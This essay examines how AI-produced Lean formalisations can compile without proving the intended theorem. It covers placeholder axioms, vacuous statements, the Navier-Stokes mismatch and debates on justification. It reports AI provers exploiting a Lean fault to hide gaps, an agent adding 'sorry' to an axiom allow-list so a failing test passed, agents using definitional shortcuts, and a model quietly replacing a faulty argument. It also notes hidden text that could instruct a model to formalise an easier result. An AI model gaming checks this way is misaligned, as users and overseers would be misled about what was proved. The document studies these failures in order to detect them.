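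Lean lets people who are formalising a long proof write "sorry" where a part is missing, so they can work on other parts first. This invokes an axiom, sorryAx, that proves any statement. The kernel accepts sorryAx because it does not distinguish justified axioms from placeholders (*Formally Verified Patent Analysis via Dependent Type Theory*, 2026). A file full of placeholders can therefore compile, so *SorryDB* (2026), a test of AI provers on unfinished Lean projects, does not treat a successful build as enough.

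Searching the text for the word "sorry" does not catch every case either. In *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, Vamshi and Yang (2026) tested AI provers on 659 problems from the Putnam mathematics competition. One model, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, produced proofs that compiled and passed the text search but still depended on sorryAx. Its developers had earlier reported that it exploited a fault in one version of Lean that let a command for finding usable theorems leave a gap without marking it.

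The audit rejected 19 of the proofs that Vamshi and Yang's search method found with 128 attempts per problem, and 11 of those it found with 32. For ordinary sampling, without the search method, it rejected 8 with 128 attempts and 4 with 32. Gusev and Bernal Neira appear to describe the same 128-attempt search result and give the total as 44 compiled proofs, so 43% were not proofs. Vamshi and Yang do not attribute the rejections to the search method, but more attempts give a model more chances to hit a fault in the checking.

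A better check is to have Lean list every axiom a proof uses. *LLM2Cert* (2026) describes a system that accepts a proof only if it uses no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones, and that also confirms the AI has not altered the theorem. Such a check works only if nobody tampers with it. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) reports that an AI agent added "sorry" to the list of permitted axioms so that a failing test would pass. An audit caught the change fourteen minutes later, and the project recorded no other case.

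An axiom list also misses assumptions that are part of the theorem itself. Suppose an AI system cannot prove Lemma 5, so it formalises theorem T as "if Lemma 5 holds, then T". The proof has no placeholder and uses only standard axioms. A reader has to read the theorem's statement to notice that T remains unproved.

### Statements that mean too little

A valid formal proof establishes nothing useful if its statement is empty. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) describes how AI agents translated a verified compiler from another proof assistant into Lean. The first full audit found 1,091 propositions that the translation had reduced to "True", which Lean can prove in one step. The project's main file also imported none of the translated parts, so a build that seemed to check everything had checked only that file. The team fixed both problems before relying on later checks.

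Other cases are harder to notice because the proofs themselves are valid, so checking the axiom list doesn't help. Gusev and Bernal Neira mention a group of AI agents that got 34 of 71 Lean tasks accepted through a shortcut in a definition. In another project, on the theory of gases, a statement about a whole class of functions turned out to cover only the zero function. An audit of Lean benchmarks found hundreds of defects, including theorems whose conditions nothing can meet. Such theorems are trivially true, like "every even prime above 10 is a perfect square", which is true because there are no such primes.

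Even an accurate formal statement may not be the theorem people wanted, and Lean cannot settle whether it is. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result allows an external force to act on the fluid, but most people who mention the problem mean the version without one. Howlett, in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, reports that the proof seems eligible for the million-dollar prize only through a "controversial loophole".

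### A wrong proof that becomes a correct one

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, examine what happens when an AI system turns a written proof into Lean. Their simplest example is the theorem that

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1

is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof. It claims that −1 is a double root and 1 a single root, so that p(x) = (x − 1)(x + 1)², and concludes that p(x) is not negative because neither factor is.

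Both claims are false. Multiplying out (x − 1)(x + 1)² gives x³ + x² − x − 1, which is −1 at x = 0, while p(0) is 1. And x − 1 is negative whenever x is below 1. The correct factorisation swaps the roots:

p(x) = (x + 1)(x − 1)².

Here the square is never negative, and x + 1 is not negative when x is at least −1, so the theorem is true.

The researchers asked the model to write the faulty argument as a Lean proof that compiles. The model used the correct factorisation instead, and Lean accepted the proof. A user who saw only the successful check could easily conclude that the original argument was right.

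The model can also replace a correct argument with a different one. Another theorem states that if A is a symmetric matrix, the diagonal entries of A² add up to at least zero. The written proof first changes coordinates to make A diagonal. The model's Lean proof skips that step and uses the fact that the sum equals the sum of the squares of all A's entries. Both proofs are valid, but Lean checked only the model's.

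If a model can prove a theorem unaided, its success in formalising a written proof in Lean is no evidence that the written proof is correct, because the model would produce a Lean proof that compiles either way. If the theorem is too hard for the model alone, success is better evidence, because the model probably needed the ideas in the text. As models improve, they will prove more theorems unaided, so a successful formalisation will be weaker evidence about the written proof.

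### Two versions of the Navier–Stokes proof

Bastounis and colleagues describe in detail two mismatches between OpenAI's Navier–Stokes manuscript and its Lean file.

One concerns an operator, N⁻¹, that undoes differentiation in a fixed direction. To control the first m derivatives of its output, the manuscript uses m + 4 derivatives of the input F, while the Lean code uses m + 5:

- manuscript: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ C ‖F‖ₘ₊₄
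- Lean: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ K ‖F‖ₘ₊₅

Here ‖F‖ₘ is the largest size reached by F or any of its derivatives up to order m, and C and K do not depend on F. Both proofs split F into waves and add up a bound for each frequency. In two dimensions, the sum is finite if the bounds shrink faster than the inverse square of the frequency. The manuscript's bounds shrink like the inverse cube, while Lean's shrink like the inverse fourth power, which requires one more derivative of F. Because Lean's estimate assumes more about F, it does not establish the manuscript's.

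The other mismatch is in a bound on the effect of pressure, which the manuscript uses to show that two solutions must coincide. Let B measure the size of the difference between the two solutions in a region whose width grows with R, and let A measure how steeply that difference varies. The bounds are:

- manuscript: (C/R) [(B + 1)B^(1/2) + R^(−3/4) B^(3/4)]
- Lean: C [(B^(1/2) + 1)(A/R + 1/R²) + R^(−7/4) B^(3/4)]

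The manuscript's last term matches Lean's after it is multiplied by 1/R. The other terms differ because Lean's version includes A. The manuscript has an inequality that limits B in terms of A, but removing A would require one that limits A in terms of B. The two versions also derive their bounds by different methods.

Bastounis and colleagues say they make no claim about whether OpenAI's written proof is correct. According to Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Formel und Code stimmen nicht überein*, the team noticed the mismatch between the written proof and the Lean code only after two weeks of detailed checking, and OpenAI confirmed it. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI said its models may have produced two different proofs, and that Hansen thinks the Lean code does reflect a solution to the problem.

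If both are right, the theorem has a machine-checked proof, but the manuscript still needs ordinary refereeing. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that mathematicians believe the proof is technically correct. That belief is better supported for the Lean version than for the manuscript.

Bastounis and colleagues go further and claim that a correct formal proof gives readers no information about the written one, which seems too strong here. In a statement that Willison quotes, OpenAI said the agents' search took about 88 hours and the formalisation, by GPT-6 Astra, another 17. The formalisation was probably that quick because it could follow much of the existing argument. If so, the Lean file is some evidence for the manuscript's overall strategy, though not for any particular estimate. The strength of that evidence depends on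 how many of the manuscript's steps have a counterpart in the code, which the two worked examples cannot establish.

### What the undecidability result implies

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can translate every mathematical text faithfully. In their example, a textbook defines n as the smallest natural number for which a certain equation has no solution in natural numbers. It then sets r = 1/(n + 1) and states that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The identity is trivial, but r is defined only if such an n exists.

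Suppose the equation is x + y − n = 0. It always has the solution x = n, y = 0, so there is no n for which it has no solution, and r is undefined. But Lean's standard function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. A careless translation therefore gives n = 0 and r = 1, and Lean correctly proves that (1 + 1)² = 1 + 2 + 1. Anyone who reads "the smallest such n" in the usual way will assume that one exists, which is the sort of hidden assumption that Azzouni's inference packages contain.

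This equation is easy to analyse, but for equations with nine or more unknowns besides n, no program can always decide whether n exists, even with an oracle for the halting problem, which would tell it whether any given program ever stops. More elaborate versions are harder still. Bastounis and colleagues conclude that faithful translation is "harder than any computational problem", meaning any problem in their hierarchy that is solvable with a finite number of limits.

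The theorem rules out a program that always gives either a faithful translation or a correct statement that none is possible. It does not rule out a translator that sometimes answers "I don't know", and people can still check particular translations. A careful author would prove that n exists before using it, and Lean could check that proof. A translator could also require such a proof before accepting any definition of this form. A more ordinary danger in practice is that a system rewarded only for output that compiles is not penalized for using convenient default values.

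### Linking written steps to checked ones

A translator could be required to formalise each line of a written proof as a separate claim before trying to prove any of them. For the faulty polynomial argument, one claim would be that p(x) = (x − 1)(x + 1)² for every x. Setting x = 0 in Lean could refute this claim and identify the line that contains the error. In the Navier–Stokes case, the translator would have to prove the bound with m + 4 derivatives or report that it had failed.

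This would not catch every flaw, because the translator might fill gaps that the author left. For example, the student's argument about multiples of 3 left out a theorem that is in Lean's library, so it would pass, though most of the mathematicians in Weber's study rejected it. A tool could report how much it added at each step and let readers judge whether the author was entitled to omit it. The translator would also have to interpret phrases such as "we may assume" or "by symmetry" before Lean could check the proof.

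Bastounis and colleagues point out that even if the Lean proof is translated back into English, someone must still check that the English matches both the code and the original argument.

AI systems can do some of this comparison, with mixed results. In 2026 Meta claimed to have translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with 45,000 verified declarations, and relied mainly on other AI systems to check that the translations were faithful. Bastounis and colleagues quote a Lean user who examined one of the books and found no accurately formalised statements, and another who found that the project had proved only what was already in Lean's library. These are critics' reports on particular books and do not give an error rate for the whole project. In the Navier–Stokes case, GPT-6 Astra described each mismatch in about three minutes, although the researchers had told it which passage worried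 them.

### Whether AI-written proofs can justify belief

Tanswell and Berg argue in *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics* that neither human nor machine checking gives AI-written proofs proper mathematical justification. They hold that such justification requires more than reliability. For example, the Miller–Rabin test can show that a number is prime with less chance of error than an ordinary proof, but mathematicians do not regard its output as a proof.

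Tanswell and Berg adapt an argument from Saul Kripke's reading of Wittgenstein, that a finite set of examples is consistent with many different rules. A language model might have learned a concept that agrees with addition except for sums above some enormous number, or except on line 1,389 of a proof, where 2 + 2 equals 5. No record of past success can rule this out. People also learn from finitely many examples, but they share a biology and a culture, and long experience shows that they seldom diverge in this way. Tanswell and Berg see no comparable reason to trust language models.

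In their view, human checking does not solve the problem because it makes the reader a "reverse centaur", the writer Cory Doctorow's term for a person who watches for mistakes while a machine does the creative work. People are bad at staying alert for rare mistakes, so checking would get harder as models became more reliable. Mathematicians also know where their colleagues tend to go wrong, but a language model can make a mistake in a line that no competent mathematician would get wrong.

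They also don't think proof assistants close the gap when a language model translates the proof. If Lean rejects the result, the error may be in the translation. If Lean accepts it, the translation may have made the theorem trivial, added an assumption or made the proof circular. A dishonest author could even hide an instruction in the text telling the model to formalise an easier result. Whoever had to inspect the formal version would again be a reverse centaur.

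The best reply starts from the computer scientist Talia Ringer's remark, quoted by Tanswell and Berg, that a language model's unreliability does not matter when it writes formal proofs of theorems that people have already stated, because the kernel checks the proofs. Suppose a mathematician states a theorem using the library's definition of addition, and the model's proof contains the step 2 + 2 = 5 on line 1,389. The kernel will reject the proof. What the kernel certifies does not depend on whatever concept of addition the model has.

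This answers the objection for the theorem, but not for an informal proof that the model writes alongside it. Tanswell and Berg could still say that trusting a kernel gives only empirical justification, as Tymoczko said of the four-colour theorem. But that would apply equally to formal proofs written by people, so it is not an objection to AI authorship. They accept that a proof can justify belief if people can check it in the usual way, but they doubt that people can do this for complex AI-written proofs. That is an empirical claim, which they acknowledge is too general to test directly as it stands.

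### The part that readers still judge

When a theorem has an audited formal proof, a reader who only wants to know whether it is true can skip the proof and check the statement and its definitions, which are usually far shorter. Anthropic's formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem took 13 million lines of Lean, but the theorem fits on one line: no positive whole numbers a, b, c and n with n above 2 satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. Most readers can judge whether a formal version matches this statement.

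A reader is also less likely to miss an error in a few definitions than in a long proof. By the chain formula, a reader with an error rate of 0.1% per item has a 98% chance of accepting 20 definitions without a mistake, compared with 37% for 1,000 proof steps. But a single wrong definition can make the theorem vacuous, and if the proof is valid, no later step will reveal the mistake.

Readers still rely on their sense of validity to judge whether a formal statement means the same thing as the theorem. They can make familiar mistakes, such as accepting "natural number" in place of "integer" or assuming that "the smallest such n" exists. Advanced theorems leave more room for these mistakes because a statement about fluids, for example, needs definitions of a solution, a smooth force and a breakdown, and each may depend on other definitions.

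Readers can test a definition by asking for a machine-checked example that satisfies all the theorem's conditions. A theorem about even primes above 10 would fail this test because no such primes exist. Readers can also check that the definition rules out a case it should exclude. The team that translated the compiler used similar checks, running examples and confirming that its validators rejected bad input.

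Gusev and Bernal Neira suggest rechecking a random sample of comparisons between formal statements and intended claims to find out how often people and AI agents get them wrong. Researchers could also measure the false acceptance rate for this shorter task by deliberately altering definitions in some of the statements.
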